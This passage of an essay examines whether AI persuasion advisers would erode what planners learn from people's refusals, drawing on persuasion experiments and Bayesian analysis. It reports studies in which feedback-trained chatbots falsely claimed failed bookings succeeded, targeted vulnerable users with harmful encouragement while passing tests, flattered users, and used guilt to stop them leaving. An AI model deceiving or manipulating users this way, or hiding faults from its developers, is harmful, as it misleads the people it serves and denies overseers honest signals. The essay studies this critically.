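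AI may also make objections easier to predict before anyone raises them. A city that knows where its tenants work could use software to identify the 40 households that won't be able to reach early shifts. It could then start the earlier bus before anyone complained, which would be better than waiting for people to resist. Or it could send those households messages about the kitchen and the school, so that they signed before looking up the journey to work. This stretches the definition of defusing, because there would be no opposition to end, but the flaw would remain and nobody would have objected to it. O'Brien and Deng think it is shrewder for officials to get ahead of resistance than to break it up, and the same list of households would help a city do so in either way.

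### When people's cooperation is no longer needed

People can also keep refusing after their refusal has stopped restraining planners. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could bring about "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover by machines. People now influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also tend to serve human interests because they need people to function. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence could weaken.

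If machines had done the planting and harvesting on Vietnam's collective farms, the villagers couldn't have made the party change anything by working slowly. Similarly, a hospital that has no cleaners at 5:30 has a reason to complain to the city about the bus, unless robots clean the wards.

In this case, people still object, and a planner can find out why by asking them, but he loses nothing by ignoring them. This may be the more serious danger, because in the history of collective farming, losses generally did more than information to change planners' minds. Planners also have less need to persuade people, since a planner has a practical reason to defuse objections only while he needs people to cooperate, or at least not to obstruct him.

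People disagree about how far this will go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. If progress stalls, planners will still need people for many kinds of work, and refusal will keep some of its force.

### If the tenant is content

There is a good argument that defusing an objection does no harm when people are free to say no. The cleaner is an adult who heard the case for moving and changed her mind. If she no longer has a complaint, it seems presumptuous for anyone else to keep making it on her behalf.

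Yeung describes a similar view in liberal political theory, which holds that a company's influence raises no further concern if people know how it works and agree to it. She doubts that people usually agree in any meaningful sense. Reading every online privacy policy one comes across would take 244 hours a year, by one estimate, and people can't foresee how companies will later use their data. She also argues that agreeing to share data isn't the same as agreeing to be deceived.

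But even if the cleaner's consent is real, whether it repairs the scheme depends on what was wrong with the scheme. If the problem was that people rejected its aim, and they have since freely come to accept it, that problem is gone. If the problem was the burden on the cleaner, and she now takes it on willingly, her claim that the city is treating her unfairly is at least weaker. If the scheme fails at its own aim, her consent makes no difference, just as the Shire Valley ridges would still have collapsed if every farmer had been glad to build them.

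Her consent also doesn't count as anyone else's. There are 39 other households with early shifts, and families who move to the estate in ten years will find the same timetable without having talked to the adviser. He might persuade all 40 households, with each agreeing freely. If nobody else needed an early bus either, perhaps the timetable was never much of a flaw. But if the cleaners quit, the hospital will struggle to keep its wards clean, and its patients had no part in these conversations.

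The cleaner has no duty to keep refusing for the sake of her neighbours or the patients. But the city knows why she objected, and it can check the bus timetable whether or not she still objects.

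## How well AI talks people out of their objections

If the city sends its tenants an AI adviser and the third premise is true, the adviser can end their objections one person at a time. If the fourth premise is also true, it can do so whether or not the objections are sound. Researchers have tested both abilities in large experiments, although the participants discussed politics, conspiracy theories, science puzzles and shares rather than bus timetables.

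### How far one conversation moves people

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk by text with one of 19 language models, including some of the most advanced available in May 2025. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed with a statement about a political issue. The model then tried to persuade them to accept a position the researchers had chosen. After the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, participants rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

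In conversation, leading commercial models raised agreement by 9 to 12 points compared with the control group. Reading a 200-word message written by AI raised it by 6 or 7 points, so AI persuades better when it can reply.

These averages include people who already agreed and had little room to move. People who start out opposed matter more for the argument about AI. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 26.1 points. Someone who started at 30 would then end at 56, slightly in favour.

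Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, so a housing department could probably afford something similar.

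None of this shows whether a human adviser would have done as well, but Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with expert persuaders. The 56 elite debaters in their contest had spent an average of eight paid hours researching the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more.

The researchers then tried to close this gap. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This improved the debaters' results by about one point, which could have been chance. Making the AI write shorter, slower replies worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than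 the coached debaters.

The AI's advantage therefore came mostly from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Making many claims is useful for winning someone over to a policy in general, but it may be less useful against a specific complaint. For example, the AI could give the hospital cleaner 37 facts about the new estate and still not address her concern about her bus.

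Human persuaders might still do better in other settings. Everyone in the contest was talking to a stranger, so it did not test the kind of influence that officials in Huashui hoped protesters' brothers and former teachers would have. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but they were no more persuasive than the others.

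### What tailoring adds

The argument about AI is partly about *personalized* influence, so we need to know how much an AI system gains from knowing whom it is talking to. In the study of 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information:

- They gave the model the participant's first rating and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on conversations that came with such reasons and nine further details, such as age, gender and party.
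- They used the same information to choose the most persuasive draft reply.

Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, so roughly 95 percent of the persuasion would have happened without it. No method of personalization added more than one point.

Other results are mixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which AI-written political messages tailored to people's demographic and political profiles did no better than untargeted ones. It also cites a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, in which tailored versions were better at changing behaviour.

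Their own experiment found a much larger effect. They asked 240 American investors to rank the shares of three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and chosen so that any order could reasonably be defended. Each investor then talked with GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model, which argued for one of the six possible orders. The researchers assigned the orders in rotation, but the model presented the one it was given as its own judgement.

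For half of the investors, the model connected its arguments to their lives, including their work, income, household, age and values. Separately, it matched its tone to the personality of half of the investors. The facts about the companies and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

Matching the tone had no reliable effect. Connecting the arguments to people's lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 percent and moved them closer to the model's recommended order. They noticed the tailoring, rating it 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.4 in the other group. They also reported feeling more influenced, but didn't rate the AI as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy.

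So people can recognize that an argument is tailored to them and still go along with it. This is discouraging for tools that only warn users about personalization. Noticing may still give some protection, but the researchers couldn't test this because they had no group that received the same tailoring without being able to notice it.

The two studies measured different things, so 0.43 points and 24 percentage points are not directly comparable. It should also be easier to change how someone ranks three similar investments than to change their view of a national policy. Personal circumstances also bear directly on the investment choice, since someone near retirement has good reason to weigh risk differently from someone who is 30. The model in Rahman and colleagues' experiment used these circumstances to support whichever order the rotation had given it, so the same investor's age could become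 a reason to prefer company A or company C, even though some of this tailoring might look like good advice.

The rehousing case seems closer to the shares than to national politics, because the tenant's job, family and income all affect whether she should move. An adviser who knows about them can find something in her life that favours the move.

Both experiments may also understate the value of dealing with people individually. Even the untailored AI could read and respond to what each person wrote, and in the investor experiment every version also started with the person's own ranking and reasons. The researchers were therefore measuring what a personal profile adds to an AI system that already has the person's objection. A planner may not need the profile if the cleaner will tell the adviser about the bus.

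### Whether it matters who is right

Most political questions have no established correct answer, so experiments on political opinion cannot directly show whether AI persuades better when it is right, but they can show whether it uses accurate facts. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims the models made and rated 81 percent of them accurate.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of these changes, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

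The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. So a planner who wants a model to persuade people has no clear reason to ask it to lie, but it may make false claims anyway.

Listeners were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much people felt it had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

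Conspiracy theories make a more direct test because most are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of these theories false. Each participant rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI system that argued either for or against it.

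The researchers first ran three experiments with versions of GPT-4o, and then a fourth with newer models from several companies:

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
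| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o promoted theories about as well as it argued against them, except when it had to be truthful. This is close to what the fourth premise claims. People rated the arguments for the theories as somewhat better, perhaps because those arguments agreed with something they already found partly credible.

The instruction to argue truthfully cut the promotional effect by roughly two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not promote the theory and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64 percent of the standard model's effect, largely because it chose true but misleading facts and left out their context. The rehousing adviser does something similar when it describes the kitchen accurately but avoids mentioning the bus.

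Unlike the models in the table, GPT-5.2, another newer model, argued against the theories in most conversations, though the researchers had also instructed it to promote them and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build a system that resists being used to promote false claims, at least in some cases.

Such a system needs accurate information. Much public writing explains why the moon landings were real, but there may be none about how ridges hold on one particular slope. A model trained on colonial farming manuals would probably have promoted the Shire Valley ridges without caveats.

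The participants in these conversations started out unsure, with an average belief of about 55 in the first experiment. People who refuse a scheme may be much surer, especially if they have seen it fail.

### Puzzles with right answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with more than 1,000 people in total, mostly American university students. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options and one correct answer, and rated their confidence, which ranged from unsure to certain. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

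In the first experiment, each person's last conversation was about a question they had little confidence about. The AI persuaded them to switch 82 percent of the time when its answer was false and 76 percent when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment gave a similar result.

The difference in how often people switched, depending on whether they started out right or wrong, was larger among more confident people. The researchers combined the conversations from all four experiments in which an adviser's past accuracy could not distort the comparison. People who were 50 percent confident switched about as often whether they had started out right or wrong. Among people who were 90 percent confident, an estimated 60 percent of those who were right switched, compared with 77 percent of those who were wrong. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures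 are less certain than they look.

If these rates applied to a planned scheme, and the adviser spoke to 100 confident people with sound objections and 100 with mistaken ones, 40 sound objections and 23 mistaken ones would remain. Most of the sound objections would be gone, but the share of objections that were sound would rise from 50% to about 63%.

The fourth premise therefore looks accurate for people who aren't sure of their objections, and less accurate for people who are. Planners learn most from the refusals of people with firsthand knowledge, such as the nurses with the unreadable barcodes, who should be among the hardest to talk out of a sound objection. But people's confidence doesn't always match their knowledge. Participants were often confidently wrong, and a tenant who has read a complicated timetable correctly may still doubt herself when a fluent adviser disagrees.

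Human advisers seemed to depend more than GPT-5 on being right. In the fourth experiment, they succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones. The figures for GPT-5 were 78 and 63 percent, although the experiment was too small to establish that truth mattered less for the AI. The human advisers did especially badly when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected earlier, succeeding only 26 percent of the time. The Huashui persuaders who agreed with the protesters had similar trouble.

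### When people push back

A person who objects can also argue back, and a good adviser would sometimes give way. A study of management consultants gave an early reason to doubt that AI would do the same. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Researchers recorded all 4,339 of their prompts.

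Many of the consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, as people are supposed to do when they check AI output. The model first responded with more statistics to support its original conclusion. When they kept questioning it, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept the conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of logical arguments, friendliness and claims about its own credibility.

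The consultants were using GPT-4 for analysis, and nobody had set it up to persuade them. In one way, that makes the result more worrying than those of experiments in which researchers instructed a model to persuade. But a record of the model's tactics doesn't show how often the consultants gave in to them, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The study is best read as a description of how one early system responded to criticism.

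Jones and colleagues counted how often more recent models gave way, although these models had been instructed to persuade. The AI abandoned its position in 4.0 percent of all conversations, and in 11.0 percent of those in which it was defending a false answer to someone who had disagreed from the start. When its answer was true, it gave way in only one conversation out of 1,467.

Nearly half of these concessions came from a single question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. If it reaches its full size on day 10, it was half that size on day 9. When the AI had to defend day 5 instead, it conceded 54 percent of the time. Anyone can check the answer during the conversation with a little arithmetic. A bus timetable is nearly as easy to check, if somebody brings it up. A farmer's claim about how his soil behaves in the rainy season is harder to check that way, so an AI adviser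 would have less reason to give way to him even when he was right.

GPT-5, the newer of the two models, did not concede in any of its 702 conversations, while human advisers conceded in 6.4 percent of theirs. Before those conversations, the researchers had removed the sourdough question and others that produced many concessions. On the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6 percent of the conversations in which it defended a false answer.

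Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was similarly persistent with the investors and kept defending its assigned ranking in 99.2 percent of conversations. These results show what a planner can expect from a current model told to persuade people, but not how the same model would respond if told to help tenants decide, or to report any objection it couldn't answer.

In the newer evidence, from the conversations about puzzles, people were also more likely to switch if the AI had flattered them in its first message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 flattered people much less often than GPT-4.5 but was still very persuasive.

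### Companion apps and goodbyes

Researchers had told the AI to persuade in all of these conversations except the consultants'. Some commercial products pressure people without instructions from a researcher. *Companion apps* offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and the companies that run them may benefit if users stay longer.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers used a GPT model to play a user on six platforms, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After the companion had replied four times, the researchers sent a natural goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each platform and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. These included suggesting that the user was hurting the companion by leaving, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

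The 1,200 responses show that AI products already on the market can respond to a user's wish to stop with an emotional appeal. The user in these tests was software, so the responses can't show how often real people would have stayed. Saying goodbye is also different from objecting to a planned scheme.

These appeals don't depend on whether the person is right. A companion that says it will be lonely gives the same reply to someone leaving for work and someone who is just bored. A user attached to the companion may feel guilty about leaving in either case. If a housing adviser encouraged that kind of attachment, it could use the attachment against any objection, including the cleaner's.

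### From changed answers to changed conduct

Most of these experiments measured what people said immediately after a conversation, but a planner needs people to do something, such as sign a form, move house or tend a field.

The donation experiment is a modest exception. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The money was real, but giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than leaving one's home.

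In the conspiracy experiments, too, people's actions did not always change along with their beliefs. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to post it. After the AI had argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had argued *for* one, the share rose by only about 9 points, which could have been due to chance, even though private belief had risen by more than 20 points. People may be more careful when others can see what they do and hold it against them.

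That result is somewhat reassuring about falsehoods, but it may not apply to a rehousing scheme. Someone who promotes a strange theory in public risks her reputation, while a tenant who signs the city's form is only doing what the authorities want and what most of her neighbours may have done already. The effect of tailoring also depended on the measure used with the investors, changing how they ranked the shares but having no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest in them.

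The effects also fade with time. A month after talking with GPT-4o about politics, people retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original change. Five to ten months after the contest with the debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. After four and a half months, the conversations about Save the Children had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

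How much this fading matters depends on what the planner needs. If the cleaner signs today and the city demolishes her building next month, changing her mind in the winter won't get her flat back. Vietnam's collective farms needed people to work willingly every day for years, so one persuasive conversation would have done little, and an adviser would have had to keep coming back.

None of these studies measured the effect of talking to an AI adviser every evening for months. Repeated contact might strengthen its influence, but there are signs that it might not. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade than other people, although people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. In the puzzle experiments, trust in the adviser started high and tended to fall when people discovered its mistakes.

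An adviser's mistakes made people harder to persuade only if they discovered the mistakes. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned the correct answer after each conversation. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row then persuaded them 61 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one that had always been right. In another group, which didn't learn the answers, the two kinds of adviser persuaded people 89 and 90 percent of the time.

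People who live under a scheme get such answers, but often too late. The cleaner will find out about the bus on her first morning at the new estate. Farmers would see ridges collapse in the first heavy rains, after weeks of digging. Sometimes, as with vaccines, a person never gets a clear answer.

Neighbours could provide the answer sooner. In the first conspiracy experiment, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims people had just heard. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points and ended lower than at the start. A tenant who had already looked up the buses might have a similar effect on the cleaner if the two compared what their advisers had told them. This would work less well if the adviser had used only true but irrelevant facts, because there would be no false claim to correct.

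The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these participants was objecting to a scheme they would have to live under. Their answers did not decide policy or put their flats or harvests at risk. They had also volunteered, usually for pay or course credit, while many tenants would close the conversation after a minute. People with more at stake might be harder to persuade, like the protesters from Huashui's most polluted villages, or they might be tired and frightened enough to give in sooner.

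A better test would follow a real scheme. A city that was asking tenants to move could offer the AI adviser to a randomly chosen half of them and give the rest an ordinary information sheet. Researchers would record who signed, who moved and who was still content a year later. They would also check independently at the start which objections were sound, and compare how often the adviser talked tenants out of sound objections with how often it talked them out of mistaken ones.

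## What planners and objectors stop learning

Suppose the planner from the earlier calculation gives every household an AI adviser. His scheme covers 1,000 households and has a 20 percent chance of being flawed. Without the adviser, about 300 households would refuse a flawed scheme and about 100 would refuse a sound one. How much he can still learn from refusals depends on which households the adviser persuades to accept the scheme and how much he knows about its success in persuading them.

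### Fewer refusals from the same scheme

If the adviser wins over 90 percent of refusers whether the scheme is flawed or sound, the planner should expect 30 refusals from a flawed scheme and 10 from a sound one. A household is still three times as likely to refuse a flawed scheme as a sound one, so each refusal has the same likelihood ratio of 3, but the planner has far fewer refusals to learn from.

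A planner who knows the 90 percent figure can usually still tell the two cases apart. A scheme with 20 or more refusals is more likely to be flawed than sound, and one with fewer is more likely to be sound. If he follows this rule, he will miss about 2 percent of flawed schemes and wrongly suspect about 0.3 percent of sound ones.

He would do much worse in a village of 100 households, where he should expect three refusals if the scheme is flawed and one if it is sound. A flaw becomes the more likely explanation only at four refusals, so he would miss about 65 percent of flawed schemes. Without the adviser, he would miss only about 1 percent. Persuasion that ignores a scheme's merits therefore does the most damage to what planners can learn from pilot projects and from problems that affect a small group, like the 40 households with early shifts.

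The planner may not know how persuasive the adviser is. He would expect 30 refusals from a flawed scheme if the adviser persuades 90 percent of would-be refusers, and the same number from a sound scheme if the adviser persuades 70 percent. If he thinks these two rates are equally likely, 30 refusals don't change his initial estimate of a 20 percent chance that the scheme is flawed.

Forgetting about the adviser altogether would be worse. A planner who expects 300 refusals if his scheme is flawed and 100 if it is sound, and then sees 30, will be almost certain that it is sound. The more persuasive the adviser is, the more certain the planner will be.

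These figures assume the adviser is equally persuasive with everyone who would otherwise refuse. Suppose instead that 50 households never talk to it and would refuse any version of the scheme, perhaps because they are landlords who would lose from it. If the adviser persuades 90 percent of the other refusers to accept, 75 households will refuse a flawed scheme and 55 a sound one. The likelihood ratio of a refusal falls from 3 to about 1.4, because most of the households still refusing would refuse whether or not the scheme was flawed.

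### Refusals held at a target

A city might pay the adviser's supplier to reduce refusals to an agreed number, say 20 households. The system then keeps trying new arguments until only 20 households still refuse. It has to win over 280 households if the scheme is flawed and 80 if it is sound, but the planner counts 20 refusals in both cases. The count has a likelihood ratio of 1, so he can't learn from it whether the scheme is flawed.

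A thermostat has the same effect. A thermometer in a heated room doesn't show how cold it is outside, though the gas bill gives a good idea. The planner could likewise ask how many households objected at first, or how many conversations the adviser needed. But once the number of refusals meets his target, he has little reason to ask, and the supplier has little reason to tell him.

### An adviser that can tell good objections from bad

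Now suppose the adviser wins over 90 percent of people whose objections are mistaken, but only 10 percent of those whose objections are sound. If the scheme is sound, all 100 refusers are mistaken, and 10 of them hold out. If the scheme is flawed, suppose 100 of the 300 refusers are mistaken and 200 have noticed the flaw. Then 190 hold out, made up of 10 who are mistaken and 180 who have noticed the flaw.

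A household is now 19 times as likely to refuse a flawed scheme as a sound one. After a single refusal, the chance of a flaw rises from 20 to 83 percent, whereas without an adviser it rose to only 43 percent.

| What the adviser does | Refusals if flawed | Refusals if sound | Likelihood ratio of one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no adviser | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| Wins over 90% of all refusers | 30 | 10 | 3 |
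| Keeps going until 20 households refuse | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Wins over 90% of mistaken refusers and 10% of sound ones | 190 | 10 | 19 |

So AI persuasion can improve the planner's information, as long as it mostly works on people who are wrong. Existing systems seem to fall between the merit-blind adviser and this one. The puzzle experiments suggest that AI would talk confident people out of 60 percent of sound objections and 77 percent of mistaken ones. At those rates, about 103 households would still refuse a flawed scheme and 23 a sound one, and the likelihood ratio of a refusal would rise from 3 to about 4.5.

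The planner could still end up worse off. In the village of 100 households, he would now miss about 10 percent of flawed schemes, up from 1 percent without the adviser. Each refusal is better evidence than before, but not by enough to offset the drop in their number. The rates come mainly from students answering puzzles, so they're only a rough guide to what villagers would do. Still, they show that an adviser can be better at ending mistaken objections than sound ones and yet leave a planner with less to learn from.

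### Blackwell's result

*Comparison of Experiments* (1951), by the mathematician David Blackwell, gives a general reason why merit-blind persuasion can't improve a planner's information. It counts one source of evidence as at least as informative as another if a person can do at least as well with it in every possible decision, however harmful the different mistakes might be.

Blackwell linked this to what is now called garbling. One source is a garbled version of another if someone could produce it by adding random noise to the other, without knowing the truth. Blackwell showed that the original is always at least as informative as the garbled version. He also proved the converse for cases with two possibilities, such as a flawed scheme and a sound one. In those cases, if one source is at least as good for every decision, the other must be a garbled version of it. *Equivalent Comparisons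 of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) established the converse more generally, building on work by other mathematicians.

A planner who had the full list of refusers from before the adviser arrived could roll a ten-sided die for each name and cross the name out unless he rolled a ten. He would end up with about 30 names if the scheme were flawed and 10 if it were sound, which is the pattern the merit-blind adviser leaves. Since he can always produce such a short list himself, he can decide at least as well from the full list as from the short one.

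This is true even if the planner has no idea how persuasive the adviser is. Wang (2022) extends Blackwell's comparison to evidence whose probabilities people don't fully understand. One source is better for everyone only if it is more informative under every belief they might hold about those probabilities. The full list of refusers meets this condition because, whatever persuasion rate the planner believes in, the adviser removes names without regard to the flaw.

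When an adviser spares sound objections, the names it removes depend on who is right. Removing names by rolling a die couldn't do that, so the adviser's list isn't a garbled version of the original. But by Blackwell's test the list isn't better for every purpose, because cooperation has become slightly weaker evidence. One cooperating household lowers the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to 17.0 percent with the adviser, compared with 16.3 percent without it. A planner who could ask only one household, and would go ahead only if the chance of a flaw was below 16.5 percent, would do better without the adviser, though few planners are in that position.

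Blackwell's result is only about information, and a planner may reasonably care about other things. If the scheme is sound, a merit-blind adviser brings in 90 households that would otherwise have missed its benefits. This could be worth some loss of information if the planner has already tested the scheme well.

### Systems that learn to prevent complaints

So far we have treated the adviser's persuasiveness as fixed. But developers can train the adviser on its users' reactions, which may teach it to prevent the complaints that would have revealed its faults.

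Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on chatbots built from small language models that had already had safety training. They used other models to simulate users and rate the responses. After each round, they trained the chatbot to give more of the responses that the simulated users liked and fewer of those they disliked.

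In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had gone through, or carried on as though there had been no error. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip, asking, for example, whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A user who drops the trip has no failed booking to complain about, so the developer doesn't find out that the tool is broken. The housing adviser does something similar when it talks about the kitchen instead of the bus.

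The researchers tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims in the booking setting, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

In a different setting, simulated users talked to a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Most of them rated responsible advice highly. Even when only 2 percent gave high ratings for encouragement to act on their urges, the chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while still advising the rest responsibly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A developer who looked at average behaviour would have concluded that the chatbot was behaving properly.

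Williams and colleagues also had a model trained in this setting write out its reasoning. It nearly always justified its harmful responses as good for the user. The researchers caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers. Still, it might reassure a well-meaning planner who read it.

These results come from simulated users and models that are now old, in settings the researchers chose because they expected problems. Later evidence from real products is milder, though some of it points the same way. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart emojis people attach to its messages. In a live test, the most heavily trained version received 28 percent more hearts than the ordinary one, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. It also said "bye" about four times as often,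 because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. A chatbot that cheerfully wraps up the conversation gives people fewer chances to mention a problem, even though this isn't deception.

People's ratings can even be higher when an AI system is at fault. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations in which an AI system might have undermined users' judgement. Those classified as moderately or severely risky had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. A thumbs-down therefore has a likelihood ratio below 1 for this kind of fault, as did the white families' refusals to accept desegregation.

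Developers can sometimes catch a misleading score by comparing it with other measures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a chatbot for social conversation. The developers compared each new version with the one before, using a scoring model they had trained on conversations from the public product. Version 12 won 70.7 percent of these comparisons, an unusually high figure, but one measure of how much people used it fell by 2.9 percent. Under a second scoring model, trained on conversations from inside the company, version 12 won only 43.7 percent of the time. The developers now treat a large gap between the two scores as a warning, and also distrust any win rate above 65 percent.

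OpenAI received a warning of this kind in April 2025 and overrode it. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings had probably helped weaken the training signal that kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a small user trial had gone well. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

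Users had complained in the meantime, according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* They also discussed the problem with each other. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments in which people tried to work out why ChatGPT was so agreeable. Some blamed training on human ratings, and others thought the company was trying to keep them engaged. These discussions were probably easier because everyone had received the same flattering model. If only 2 percent had, as in the therapist experiment, those users would have had trouble finding anyone who recognised what they were describing.

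### What people learn from each other's refusals

When a tenant refuses to move, her neighbours and the planner both learn that she has doubts. The neighbours may have had the same doubts and thought they were alone.

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* in 1987 for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of perceived social pressure. If enough people do this, an unpopular policy looks popular. People who hide a preference also have to hide any knowledge that would reveal it. A tenant who pretends to like the new estate can't easily point out that the first bus arrives after her shift starts, so her neighbours don't learn about the bus from her.

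One person can determine whether many others speak up. Suppose ten tenants privately dislike the move. Ana will complain at the residents' meeting whatever the others do. Ben will complain if one other person does, the third tenant will if two others do, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to hear nine. Ana speaks, so Ben speaks, and soon all ten have complained. But if the adviser wins Ben over the evening before, Ana complains alone. The third tenant has heard only one complaint, so she keeps quiet, and so do the other seven. The adviser has changed only Ben's mind, but eight others who dislike the move go home believing that almost everybody else is happy with it. Kuran used chains like this to explain why revolutions can take nearly everyone by surprise.

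The demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, are the best-known case of such a chain starting. In 1953 the regime crushed a revolt by about 500,000 people, and for the next 36 years practically no mass protests took place. Then, starting on September 25, 1989, people in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row (Lohmann, 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). About 70,000 marched on October 9, and the security forces didn't shoot. More than 300,000 marched on November 6. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and within a year East Germany no longer existed.

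In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations, held between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which people's actions reveal something they know and lead others to act too. Many East Germans had bad experiences of the regime but didn't know how many others did. When more people marched than expected, those at home learned that discontent was more common than they had thought, and some joined in the following Monday.

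On this account, the turnout of moderates is the most informative. A committed dissident would march against almost any communist government, so his neighbours learn little about their own when he marches. They learn more when a cautious schoolteacher does. For the same reason, a landlord's refusal is weak evidence against land reform.

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp argues from 1990 surveys that protesters overestimated their chances of success, and he considers Lohmann's model unrealistic. Lohmann finds the survey data inadequate. If Opp is right, the size of the crowds partly reflected hope, so people could have learned less about the regime from it. *Diffuse Social Movement Organizations as Focal Points for Novel Demands under Repression* (2025) points to opposition groups such as New Forum, which gave people something to rally around when they took up the new demand for reunification.

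Being in a crowd also changed what people dared to do. Dale's *Who were ‘the people’?* quotes a protester who walked into the Leipzig crowd alone and began to chant, quietly at first and then louder. The protester saw the police "but felt no fear".

### Persuading each doubter alone

An adviser that talks to people one at a time could prevent a cascade without any police. It should work best on moderates, since unsure people in the puzzle experiments were easy to persuade even when they had been right. If the same is true of objections to a scheme, the adviser will win over many of the cautious people whose refusal would have impressed their neighbours, and those still refusing will mostly be the people everybody expected to refuse.

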